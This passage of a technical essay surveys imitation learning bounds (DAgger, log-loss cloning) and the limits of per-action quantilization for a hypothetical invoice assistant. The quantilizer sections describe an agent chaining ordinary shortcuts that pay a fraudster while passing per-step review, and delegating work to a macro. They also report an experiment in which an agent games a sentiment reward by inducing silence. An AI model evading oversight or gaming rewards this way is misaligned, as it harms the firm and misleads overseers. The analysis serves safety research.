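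Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original loop. At each turn a random draw decided whether the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher model acted, and the teacher's share of turns shrank over the rounds. The teacher labelled every turn, whichever model had acted. The students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,338 software tasks. The table gives the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that they solved.

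| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation the student acts alone, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's on the states the student reaches. The main idea is the same as DAgger's, but the student doesn't get the teacher's help early on, when a weak student mostly produces hopeless runs. After 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20% of a 100-task subset with DAgger and 13% with distillation. In the row where the teacher finishes, the student hands over to the teacher as in AggreVaTe, but the method doesn't use AggreVaTe's cost-to-go labels.

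The researchers also measured the KL divergence between student and teacher on the states that the smaller student reached in its own runs. With cloning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 per token, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The theory of covariate shift predicts this, since more training on the teacher's states does little to improve imitation on the student's own. DAgger outperformed cloning by 4.4 points (about 20 tasks) for the smaller student and 6.4 points for the larger. Neither this study nor Lauffer's varied the task length to test whether the gain grows with it. Bug fixing is also a favourable case, because an agent can usually undo a bad edit.

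*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that step-by-step labels are wrong for such agents, because many actions turn out to be right or wrong only later and the teacher also makes mistakes. Li and colleagues' results count against the strong form of this objection, since their step-by-step labels did better than letting the teacher finish. But their teacher was much better than their students, and its mistakes would matter more if the gap were narrower.

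### When the expert is a person

In the studies of language-model agents, the expert was another model, which can read a long history in full at every turn and doesn't get tired. A clerk labelling step 180 of the imitator's run has to work out what the imitator has already done from a screen that shows only part of that history. A clerk who doesn't notice that the spreadsheet mixes two years will probably choose the label "send the payment list", and DAgger then trains the imitator to send it.

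Labelling in real time is difficult for other reasons. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes training a small drone to fly with DAgger. From the second round on, the policy flew the drone while the pilot moved a joystick that only recorded labels. Pilots got no feedback on their commands, so the researchers drew a line on the camera image that moved left or right with the joystick. The pilots also had to react to the drone's moves instead of planning their own, which delayed the labels. They could not safely let the drone go everywhere its policy took it, so they collected only a subset of the data DAgger calls for. DAgger's guarantee then holds only if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region. An invoice assistant that practised on live accounts would raise the same safety problem, since some of its errors would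 send real money.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) tested whether labelling the robot's own states is worth the extra effort, in a grid world and on a real robot that separates objects. This labelling could beat ordinary demonstrations for simple models such as linear classifiers. With enough data and more flexible models, such as deep networks, demonstrations could do about as well, and people found them easier to give correctly. The 2011 kart and Mario learners were all linear, so DAgger probably helps a modern network less than it helped them.

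Inconsistent labels limit how low ε can go. If two equally good clerks choose different actions on 2% of screens, an imitator that copies one of them perfectly still has an error rate of 0.02 when the other provides the labels. At T = 300 and µ = 1, µTε is then 6, even though the imitator acts as well as the clerk who labels its states.

The amount of labelling also grows with the horizon. Ross and colleagues' guarantee for finite data requires on the order of T² runs, though they suggest a finer analysis could reduce this to about T log T. For T = 300, the smaller figure is about 1,700 runs, or 510,000 labels, before any constant factor. At ten seconds a label, a clerk would need about 1,400 hours. Fewer labels can be enough in practice, and the kart needed only about 15,000. Those took 50 minutes of driving because a racing driver can label five images a second, which a clerk checking a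 payment list could not do.

### Letting the human take over

Many developers now let the person take control instead of labelling every state. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), an expert watches the policy work, steps in when it goes wrong, brings it back to a safe state and then hands back control. The expert's actions during the takeover become training data. In other versions, the robot asks for help when its estimated uncertainty or risk is high. *Physical AI* notes that these versions depend on the accuracy of the estimates. Taking over is more natural than steering a disconnected joystick, and it saves effort, but the policy gets no correct label for the wrong actions it took before the person stepped in.

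*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies what happens when people step in late. In a driving simulator, human experts sometimes failed to react in time, sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. A late takeover shows the policy how to brake in front of an obstacle but not how to avoid drifting towards it. The researchers measured the effect on a simulated walking body, with a program as the expert, by training policies with HG-DAgger on datasets of equal size. The average score was 4,165 when the takeovers came early, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one.

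They have the expert rate afterwards how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale from a minor slip to a crash. A model then learns which stretches of driving tend to lead to takeovers, and training steers the policy away from them. On a simulated motorway, with more than 2,200 takeovers, 34% of runs with this method ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 85% with HG-DAgger. At a busy junction, the figures were 40% and 45%, and the two methods completed about the same share of turns. Part of the motorway gain may come from the unusually large number of takeovers there.

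Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, tried to get more training data from each takeover without using more of the expert's time. An earlier method, DART, added noise to the expert's controls during demonstrations so that the recordings would include recoveries, but this made the expert's work harder. Wang and Kantor add the noise afterwards by computer. They compare the policy's predicted movements with the expert's recorded ones to find the directions in which the policy errs, and use simulated runs to estimate how far it drifts. They then generate robot positions scattered around the recorded path to match those directions and distances, and label each with a smooth movement back to the path. The expert still has to provide takeovers in each round, and in these experiments the expert was a path-planning program.

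The first test was a flat, three-jointed arm reaching past obstacles. Cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. HG-DAgger reached 79.9% after one round of takeovers and 87.3% after five, and the added noise raised these figures to 82.0% and 89.3%. These results matched those of the best fixed noise level chosen in hindsight. In a realistic 3D simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, HG-DAgger did no better than cloning, at about 58%. With the noise, success was 68.8% after one round but 63.4% after two, with an uncertainty of more than 4 points either way. Most failures there were collisions in the first second, where the policy had few takeovers to learn from.

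Like Pomerleau's shifted camera images, the method needs a simple rule for recovering from errors, and spreadsheets have no such rule. Matching the noise to the imitator's own errors would also require a measure of how far its spreadsheet is from the clerk's. Such a measure would be hard to define, because a single wrong digit in a bank account number can matter more than a hundred misaligned cells.

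## The view that better training removes most of the horizon penalty

DAgger could take 1,400 hours of a clerk's time, so it matters whether ordinary recordings would work as well. Foster and colleagues proved that they often can. When a developer clones with log loss, the bound on the extra cost can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T². If the total cost of a run is capped, the bound need not grow with T at all. These results assume that the set of policies being searched contains the expert's own (the realizable case) and that the imitator uses the same parameters at every step. Growth in proportion to T also generally requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, which clerks do not do.

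### Where the older analysis loses a factor of T

Suppose the developer has n recorded runs and picks the best-fitting policy from a finite set Π with |Π| members. The older analysis then has two steps.

1. *Learning.* The chosen policy's error rate ε on the clerks' states is at most of order log|Π|/n.
2. *Acting.* That error rate adds at most RTε to the expected cost, where R is the most that one run can cost.

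Together they give an extra cost of order RT log|Π|/n, or T² log|Π|/n if every step can cost 1.

Each step is tight by itself. Although a run of 300 decisions contains 300 labelled examples, ε need not fall as runs get longer, because the decisions in a run depend on one another. An unusual month may supply 300 unusual decisions while an ordinary month supplies none. The locked ledger shows that the acting step can be exact too. But the two steps are tight under different patterns of error, and multiplying them counts both patterns against the imitator at once.

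Suppose two imitators are each wrong on 0.1% of the clerks' steps. Imitator A copies the clerks perfectly except in the one month in 1,000 when the company changes currency, and in that month it gets all 300 decisions wrong. Imitator B makes a single mistake in each of the 30% of months that include a credit note. The acting step allows for 30% of months being ruined in either case, which is right for B but 300 times too high for A. Training on 1,000 recorded months would rule out B, because it disagrees with about 300 of them. Training may well not rule out A, because there is a 37% chance that none of those months includes a currency change. The imitators that remain after training are therefore like A, with mistakes in few runs.

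### Fitting whole runs with log loss

The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each state. Its logarithm is a sum, and the environment's part of that sum is the same for every policy. The log losses of the steps therefore add up to the log loss of the whole run, apart from a constant. A developer who minimises the per-step loss is also choosing the policy that makes the complete recordings most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation.

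Foster and colleagues measure how close the result is with the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions of runs, P for the expert and Q for the imitator:

D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))², added up over all possible runs.

D² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no run in common. Telling the two policies apart takes roughly 1/D² runs. If the expert always produces the same run and the imitator produces it 99% of the time, D² is about 0.01, so telling them apart takes about 100 runs. If the expert instead chooses between two acceptable runs with equal probability, and the imitator chooses them 51% and 49% of the time, D² is only 0.0001, so it takes about 10,000 runs. The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases.

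If Π contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss cloning achieves

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon does not appear. The result also holds for experts whose actions vary.

### From a distance between runs to an extra cost

For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, Foster and colleagues convert this distance into a cost using ρ, the probability that the two policies disagree at least once during a run. To compare them, one policy acts while the other names the action it would have taken in each state along the way.

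1. A run without a disagreement costs the same under both policies, and a run with one costs at most R more. The imitator's extra cost is therefore at most Rρ, with the clerk acting.
2. The value of ρ is the same whichever policy acts. A run in which both agree throughout has the same probability either way, because the same factors go into the product.
3. When the expert is deterministic, ρ is at most 4D².

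Item 2 corrects the step where the older analysis goes wrong. After wrongly closing the month, an imitator may make 299 more wrong clicks, so its error rate on its own states can be 300 times its error rate on the clerk's. The number of runs with any disagreement is the same whether it is counted on the clerk's states or the imitator's, so moving from one to the other adds no penalty.

Combining the pieces gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

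J(imitator) ≤ J(human) + 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, the extra chance of failing a pass-or-fail task is at most 1.5%, whether the task has 30 decisions or 3,000.

The logarithm of the number of policies is a poor measure of complexity for a neural network. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has a log|Π| of about 22 million, so the bound would give no useful guarantee until the developer had nearly 180 million runs. Foster and colleagues give refined bounds for infinite sets of policies, which depend on T only logarithmically for simple parametric families, but they leave open how to measure the complexity of policies in general. Their theorem is more informative about how the loss changes with T than about how large it is.

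In the realizable, deterministic case, counting mistakes instead of using log loss gives a similar bound, provided that training gets the count to zero. If the count ends slightly above zero, the factor of T can return. Log loss is less sensitive to incomplete training, since a shortfall of x in the average log loss of a whole run adds only about Rx to the bound. But a shortfall of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.3 over 300 steps, so a developer who tracks the average loss per step has to aim for a smaller shortfall on longer tasks.

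### One policy for every step, or a separate one for each

The bound is independent of T only if log|Π| is too. log|Π| does not depend on T when the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does when it writes a text word by word. Forward training instead uses a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 41 learns nothing from recordings of step 40, so log|Π| grows in proportion to T. The extra cost is then of order T when the total cost is capped, and of order T² when costs add up step by step.

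The order-ST²/N limit of Rajaraman and colleagues, for S states and N runs, applies to this unshared case. States that clerks reach often will be in the recordings, and states they almost never reach hardly matter, so the worst states are those that come up about once in N runs. Each state adds at most order 1/N to the average error rate, so S states add at most order S/N. Substituting this rate for ε in the T²ε bound gives their upper bound of order ST²/N.

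The matching lower bound comes from a task built out of such states. The expert's action leads to a fresh random draw of the next state, and every other action leads to a dead end for the rest of the run. One state is common, and each of the others comes up with probability 1/(N+1) per draw, where N is the number of recordings. At any given step, each rare state has about a 37% chance of being missing from the recordings, in which case the learner has to guess. Letting the learner act and consult the expert doesn't help. If it departs from the expert's action, it learns nothing more from that run, so its best plan is to follow the expert, which yields the same data as a recording.

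Foster and colleagues consider the shared case the relevant one in practice, since nearly all imitation learning experiments share parameters across steps. The table shows how the number of recorded runs must grow with T to keep the extra cost fixed.

| Expert and imitator | Total cost of a run has a fixed cap | Every step can cost up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | No growth | In proportion to T |
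| Deterministic expert, separate policy per step | In proportion to T | In proportion to T² |
| Varying expert, shared parameters | No growth | In proportion to T² |
| Varying expert, shared parameters, no single choice matters much | No growth | In proportion to T |

### When the expert's actions vary

Clerks handle the same disputed invoice in different ways, so they belong in the last two rows. A quantilizer depends on this variety. If every clerk always emailed the supplier, the best tenth of the base distribution would also be emailing the supplier, and the quantilizer would just be an imitator. The relevant results here are therefore those for varying experts.

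The proof for deterministic experts does not carry over, because two clerks with identical habits will still disagree somewhere in a run, and ρ is large even for a perfect copy. Foster and colleagues instead obtain a bound that depends on a variance σ². At each step, take the expected cost of the rest of the run before the expert chooses and again after the choice. Square the difference, average it, and add up over the steps. Leaving out constants and a factor of log n, the extra cost is at most

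√(σ² log|Π|/n) + R log|Π|/n.

The variance is at most R², so the bound still doesn't depend on T when the total cost has a fixed cap. But cutting the extra failure rate from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many recordings for a deterministic expert, and up to a hundred times as many for a varying one.

Variation in behaviour that doesn't affect the expected cost adds nothing to σ². If emailing the supplier and asking the manager have the same expected cost, the imitator can choose them in slightly wrong proportions without changing that cost. In the disputed-invoice table, the costs have a standard deviation of about £223, against a worst case of £5,000. More than 99% of the variance comes from the 0.2% of cases in which a clerk deletes the query. If this were the only choice in the run that affected the cost, the leading term would be under 5% of its worst-case value.

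When every step can cost 1, R equals T and σ² can be as large as T², so the number of runs needed grows with T² again. Foster and colleagues use a task divided into blocks of K steps to show that this growth is unavoidable. At the start of each block, the expert picks one of two options with slightly unequal probabilities, and that choice determines the cost of the whole block. The learner never sees the costs, so it can't tell which option is better and has to match the expert's proportions.

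A learner trained on 1,000 recorded runs of 300 steps has only 1,000 choices to learn from if one choice settles each whole run (K = 300). Its estimate of a near-even proportion will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, which adds about 4.7 units of cost over 300 steps. If each choice affects only its own step (K = 1), the learner has 300,000 choices to learn from, and the error falls to about 0.09 points, which adds less than 0.3 units. With K = T, doubling the horizon doubles the cost of a given error without adding any choices to learn from, so the developer needs four times as many runs to keep that cost the same.

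The square disappears under a version of recoverability that counts differences in both directions. This version, µ̃, is the most that one action can change the expected outcome, for better or worse, if the expert acts from then on. Then σ² is at most µ̃²T, so for a small µ̃ the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to T. Whether ordinary recoverability µ would be enough is an open question. A clerk's choice between emailing and phoning probably has a small µ̃, but the choice of which bank details to save in the supplier file may not.

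Rajaraman and colleagues had earlier proved a bound for varying experts that looks better because it has no square root. They analysed a learner that copies the observed proportions in every recorded state and acts at random elsewhere, which is equivalent to minimising log loss when each state has its own entry in a table. Its expected extra cost is at most of order ST² log(N)/N. The two results are compatible because this one is an average over all the datasets the learner might have received. If the true proportion is 50%, and one dataset puts it at 48% and another at 52%, the errors cancel in the average, but each imitator is still off by two points. A firm trains its assistant on one dataset, so the bound with the square root describes its position better.

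For language models, the capped case may often be the natural one. The state is the prompt plus the words written so far, and someone scores the finished text. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) restate the guarantee for any score between 0 and 1. The imitator's average score is at most D below the expert's. If D² is 0.01, the imitator's average is at most 0.1 lower, however long the text is and whatever the score measures. They also prove that the guarantee can fail when the model cannot represent the expert.

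### What interactive labelling can still add

These results seem to conflict with the case for DAgger. Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning on every problem, even when mistakes are easy to repair. Their example has ordinary runs and rare runs, and a run never changes from one kind to the other. Two candidate experts behave identically in ordinary runs and oppositely in rare ones. Each wrong action counts as one error and has no later effect, so µ = 1. If rare runs come up less than once in n, the learner will probably not see one in training. Asking the expert questions doesn't help, because the learner's own actions can't bring about a rare run. It then has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to T errors in every rare run, for an average of order T/n. Cloning already achieves that order. The block task shows the same limit for varying experts,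 because asking supplies no more choices per run than watching.

This rules out an advantage for interaction that holds for every set of policies, but interaction can still help on particular tasks. With a separate policy for each step, a log-loss version of DAgger replaces R in the bound with µ, which is a large improvement when mistakes are easy to repair.

Interaction can also let the learner avoid a hard imitation problem. Suppose clerks fill in a reference code by choosing at random among the 500 valid codes out of 1,000. An invalid code opens a correction screen with two buttons, one of which fixes the error without penalty. The recordings never show that screen. Cloning that tries to reproduce the clerks' full range of codes needs a number of recordings proportional to the number of codes. An interactive learner can type codes at random, reach the correction screen about half the time,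 and ask a clerk which button to press. Seven runs give it a 99% chance of getting the answer. Foster and colleagues, whose two-step example this follows, admit that it is somewhat contrived, but it illustrates a real reason to ask a clerk, which is that learning to repair a mistake can be much easier than learning never to make it.

DAgger beat cloning in Li and colleagues' software tests, but perhaps only because their students were too small to represent the much larger teacher. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this explanation on a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems. They created an expert by improving a small language model with reinforcement learning, then trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate it. This ensured that the student could represent the expert. Cloning matched the expert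 on all three tasks, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the demonstrations came from a source the student could not represent, such as a much stronger model, cloning fell well short.

### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by varying the horizon. For each horizon, they recorded an expert network, trained a new network of the same design on the recordings, and rescaled rewards so that the expert's average total reward was at most 1. The rescaling keeps R roughly fixed as T grows.

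In Walker2d, a simulated figure learns to walk by moving its joints, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots at enemies. Both experts were trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers made them deterministic by having them always take the average or most probable action. Across horizons from 50 to 500 steps and different numbers of recorded runs, the imitator's shortfall was largely independent of the horizon. In BeamRider it even shrank as runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples. In Walker2d, with 500 runs of 500 steps, the estimated Hellinger distance closely tracked the imitator's reward during training.

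These tests cover a favourable case that is capped, realizable and deterministic. Walking for 500 steps needs the same skill as walking for 50, whereas a longer office task usually brings new kinds of decision. Cloning with squared error also did about as well as log loss on Walker2d, so the experiment supports a weak effect of the horizon but does not show that log loss explains it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the horizon from 50 to 450 and found cloning competitive on an easier walking task but worse on a simulated humanoid and dog. It attributes the effect of the horizon mainly to misspecification. Joint movements are continuous actions, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) warns of much faster error growth with such actions.

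The language test gave a different result. The expert was a small 6-layer transformer trained to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. A second transformer of the same size learned from the expert's output and scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of recordings fixed, this imitator did worse as the strings got longer, even though the score was capped and the transformer shared its parameters across steps. The imitator's shortfall also rose slightly with the horizon in a simple driving game.

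Foster and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. A longer string has more open brackets to keep track of, so the policy becomes more complex and log|Π| grows. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, rose steeply with T for the brackets but only a little for the driving game. This fits the theory, but it gives developers only limited reassurance, because a 300-step office task will need more recordings than a 30-step one if it needs a more complicated policy.

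### Experts who make slips

All these guarantees compare the imitator with the expert as recorded, including the expert's mistakes. Recorded clerks occasionally mistype an amount, and a developer might want the assistant to match a clerk who doesn't. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares one researcher with the 2024 result, shows that the horizon penalty returns in a much worse form under this goal.

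In one model of noisy demonstrations, the recorded expert follows the clean policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts from a noise distribution. A run of T steps is free of noise with probability (1 − η)^T, which is 0.004% at η = 1% and T = 1,000. Once η exceeds about 1/T, the number of recordings needed to match the clean expert grows exponentially with T, even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution. Cloning still learns the noisy expert's runs well, but the clean expert's runs are a vanishing fraction of those runs.

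The learner can avoid exponential dependence on the horizon by choosing which actions to carry out and asking the expert for a label in each state. A slip by the expert then corrupts a label but doesn't change the course of the run. If the noise is known, on the order of T² log|Π| runs are enough for a fixed accuracy and a fixed η. If the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is mild and spread over many actions, the number of runs needed again doesn't depend on the horizon.

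Sriraman and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks. The first was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with an expert that was corrupted on 20% of steps or not at all. The second was school mathematics problems, with an expert that sampled its words at an ordinary or a very high level of randomness. Interactive training did far better than cloning when the expert was noisy, but cloning remained competitive when the expert was clean.

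The clerks' mistakes matter less for a quantilizer, because its bound is relative to their behaviour with those mistakes included. The exponential penalty arises only if the designer wants a base distribution with fewer mistakes than the recorded behaviour.

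## The view that limits on each action do not limit a long run

Even if cloning works perfectly, so that the imitator gives every action the same probability as the clerks do in every state, a quantilizer built on this copy will still drift away from the clerks, because it is designed to depart from them at each decision. In a single decision, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The obvious way to run a quantilizer through a month's invoices is to apply the fraction q afresh at every step, which is called *per-action quantilization*. Over T decisions the limits multiply, so a complete run can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it was under the clerks.

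### How the factor grows

The environment responds in the same way to the quantilizer and to the clerks, so its terms cancel when the probability of a run under one is divided by its probability under the other:

P(run under quantilizer) / P(run under clerks) = Q(a₁|s₁)/p(a₁|s₁) × … × Q(a_T|s_T)/p(a_T|s_T) ≤ (1/q)^T.

As with a single decision, the same factor limits any cost that is never negative, so the quantilizer's expected cost per run is at most (1/q)^T times the clerks'.

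| Fraction q | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | about 38,000 | about 5 × 10¹³ |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 20 |

A 0.9-quantilizer departs only slightly from what clerks do, avoiding just the lowest-ranked tenth of their actions at each decision. But if clerks cause some disaster in one month out of a million, the bound for 100 decisions allows this agent to cause it in up to 3.8% of months. Over the 300 decisions of the invoice task, the bound exceeds 100% for any disaster that clerks cause more than once in about 50 trillion months.

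Taylor recognised the problem in the original paper, which, according to MIRI's summary, shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In the formal treatment of multi-step tasks, Carey avoids multiplying the per-action limits by defining an "action" as a complete policy, so the theorem still concerns a single choice.

### Ten ordinary shortcuts

A simple example reaches the bound exactly. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails a firm new bank details. The firm loses money only if whoever handles the account takes ten shortcuts in a row, such as accepting the new details without a phone call and skipping the test payment. Any other choice at any step exposes the fraud. At each step, clerks take the shortcut one time in ten, whatever they did before, and the shortcut has the highest estimated utility because it saves time.

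A clerk takes all ten shortcuts with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If a million firms received such an email every month, clerks would lose the money about once in 830 years. At every step, the shortcut makes up the entire fraction of actions that a 0.1-quantilizer keeps, so the quantilizer takes all ten and always pays the fraudster. With £1 million at stake, the expected loss per email is a hundredth of a penny with a clerk and £1 million with the quantilizer.

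A reviewer who checked each action against the clerks' habits would find nothing unusual, because at each step one clerk in ten does the same thing. Random sampling gives no protection either, since only one action is left to sample.

The shortcut doesn't have to fill the kept fraction exactly. If clerks take each shortcut only 5% of the time, the quantilizer takes each one half the time and completes all ten in about one email out of 1,000, which is still ten billion times as often as the clerks. But the utility estimate has to favour the shortcut at every step. If enough other actions outrank it to push it out of the kept tenth at even one of the ten steps, the fraud can never succeed.

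Such agreement across ten steps would be a coincidence if the estimate scored each step separately. It is much less surprising if the estimate scores an action by its likely outcome, such as the number of invoices closed by the end of the month. When a harmful route leads to a high-scoring outcome, every step along it scores well for that reason. A quantilizer with good foresight is therefore more exposed to this problem than a short-sighted one.

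A large likelihood ratio does not by itself indicate harm. When the top tenth consists of whole actions, every ten-step run that a 0.1-quantilizer produces is ten billion times as likely under the quantilizer as under the clerks. It would also be extremely rare for a clerk to be among the most careful tenth at each of ten steps. Because of the factor (1/q)^T, the guarantee no longer rules out rare disasters, and whether they happen depends on which actions score highly on the utility estimate.

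The same reasoning weakens another advantage claimed for quantilizers. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might reach it by building a maximizer to do the work. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximizer counts as bizarre under the base distribution. But few clerks would find it bizarre to write a spreadsheet formula, turn it into a macro, give the macro access to the payment file and schedule it to run overnight. If the utility estimate favours each step, a per-action limit may not prevent the quantilizer from delegating the job.

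### When the steps do not interact

Per-action quantilization keeps the original guarantee for a series of independent games in which both utility and cost add up across the games, an important case that Taylor's paper considers. An example is an assistant that settles T disputed invoices, where its handling of one does not affect which disputes come later and the total cost is the sum of the costs of each dispute.

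1. The situation in round t has the same distribution whether the clerks or the quantilizer handled the earlier rounds.
2. In each situation, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the clerks', by the one-decision bound. The same is therefore true of the average over situations.
3. Adding up the T rounds gives a total cost of at most 1/q times the clerks' total.

For 300 invoices like the one in the earlier table, the clerks would cost the firm £3,420 and the 0.1-quantilizer £34,200. The quantilizer would cost 10 times as much as the clerks for any number of invoices.

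This argument holds only if costs add up and situations don't change. Suppose the firm can absorb an occasional £5,000 loss but becomes insolvent if five queries are wrongly deleted in one month. Clerks wrongly delete 0.2% of queries, so they would bankrupt the firm in about 0.04% of months. The quantilizer wrongly deletes 2% and would bankrupt it in about 72% of months, almost 1,900 times as often. The disputes are still independent, but the harm now depends on how many go wrong in the same month.

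Real office work lies between the two extremes. Decisions about one supplier's invoice affect one another, but a mistake there may not affect the next supplier's invoice. If a month consists of 30 separate invoices with ten decisions each, and costs add up across invoices, each invoice can be treated as one block. The bound is then (1/q)¹⁰ instead of (1/q)³⁰⁰. For q = 0.9, it is about 2.9 instead of about 50 trillion. But a developer can't just assume that invoices are independent, because errors in shared records such as the supplier file carry over.

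The damage is also limited when mistakes are easy to repair. The handover argument used for DAgger applies to a quantilizer too. If replacing the clerk's decision with the quantilizer's at one step adds at most µ to the expected cost, then over T steps the quantilizer's expected cost exceeds the clerks' by at most µT. For example, if no single action can add more than £20, the extra expected cost of 300 decisions is at most £6,000, whatever q is. This is a limit in pounds, and it is useful only if µ is small. In the fraud example, a clerk who takes over after nine shortcuts still has a one-in-ten chance of taking the last. Taking it therefore adds £900,000 to the expected cost, so µ is at least that large.

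### Adding up KL divergence

Developers often keep an agent close to its base policy by penalising KL divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, instead of capping the ratio. In the disputed-invoice table, the quantilizer is ten times as likely as the clerks to take each of the first two actions and seven times as likely to make the phone call. Its KL divergence from the clerks is 0.3 × log 10 + 0.7 × log 7, or about 2.05 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A 0.1-quantilizer's KL divergence in one decision can be at most log 10, or about 2.30 nats.

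Logarithms turn the product of per-step probabilities into a sum, so the divergence of a whole run is the expected total of the per-step divergences, averaged over the states that the quantilizer itself reaches. Cohen and colleagues point this out for agents that choose their actions in sequence, and their definition also takes the worst case over everything the environment might show the agent. If every step diverges by at most κ, the run diverges by at most Tκ. Even a limit of 0.033 nats per decision allows about 10 nats over 300 decisions, which is enough to turn an event that happens in one run out of 22,000 into a certainty.

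A KL limit is also looser than a cap on the ratio, because it restricts only the average log ratio. If clerks cause a certain disaster in one month out of a million, a rule that no run may become more than 22,000 times as likely keeps the agent from causing it in more than 2.2% of months. A KL limit of 10 nats allows the agent to cause it in about 76% of months, because the months without a disaster bring the average down.

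Cohen and colleagues' experiments illustrate how an agent can use such a budget. They trained a language-model agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral, a language model without this training, was the base policy and also wrote the student's part. Each agent had a total of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so even the larger budget came to less than 0.08 nats per token.

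The agents spread the divergence unevenly. The 20-nat agent used much of its budget in the opening exchanges on saying nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, further empty turns became more likely under the base model too, so staying silent added very little divergence. Token by token, the later behaviour was close to the base policy, although the conversation as a whole was far from anything the base model would normally write. An automated judge, GPT-3.5, preferred the untuned model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in about 89% of comparisons.

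The researchers then made the conversations longer without increasing the total budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Despite the lower average, the 10-nat agents fell silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents did so more often. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL divergence instead of divergence per token. These were a few training runs in one artificial game, but the mechanism seems general. An agent needs to use its divergence budget only once to change course, and it then collects the reward for the rest of the run.

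The same thing could happen with a perfect copy of the clerks. In the fraud example, clerks take each shortcut one time in ten regardless of what went before, but real clerks who have already skipped several checks may well be more likely to skip the next. The quantilizer's early shortcuts would then lead it into states where careless actions are normal for the people it copies.

### How little selection a safe limit leaves

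A designer could accept that the per-step factors multiply and choose q close enough to 1 to keep the whole run within a chosen factor. For a factor of 10 over T steps, q has to be 10^(−1/T). The table shows the result for several horizons. The last column gives the quantilizer's average gain per step in standard deviations, assuming that the estimated utility of the clerks' actions follows a bell curve.

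| Horizon T | Required q | Share of the clerks' behaviour excluded at each step | Gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 21% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 2.3% | 0.055 |
| 300 | 0.992 | 0.8% | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.007 |

For the invoice task, the quantilizer can exclude only the lowest-ranked 0.8% of the clerks' behaviour at each step. In the disputed-invoice state, this raises the average estimated utility only from 4.48 to 4.49, so the assistant would be almost a plain imitator.

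The designer doesn't have to spread the factor evenly across the steps. The bound depends only on the product of the per-step fractions, so the assistant could use q = 0.1 for one decision and imitate the clerks for the other 299. That makes sense if one decision matters far more than the rest. If all 300 matter equally and their utilities add up, spreading the selection evenly is better. It gains about 6.4 standard deviations in total, compared with 1.75 from a single decision. Both gains are far smaller than the 526 standard deviations the 0.1-quantilizer would gain over all 300 steps, but the 0.1-quantilizer has no useful guarantee over that many steps.

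A guarantee against every possible cost function requires these budgets. If most decisions are independent, a designer can use a much smaller q, but has to justify that assumption for the particular task.

### Likely actions and unlikely plans

An exchange on the forum LessWrong concerned whether an agent could choose its actions one at a time without this loss. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen notes that a real agent cannot choose a sequence of actions all at once, because it has to react to its environment. Gillen proposes splitting the designer's desired distribution over complete plans into a distribution for the first action, one for the second action given the first, and so on. If the actions affect the cost independently, this amounts to quantilizing each one separately. If they interact, the agent in effect quantilizes over combinations of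 actions, so the method does not need the cost-independence assumption in Taylor's paper.

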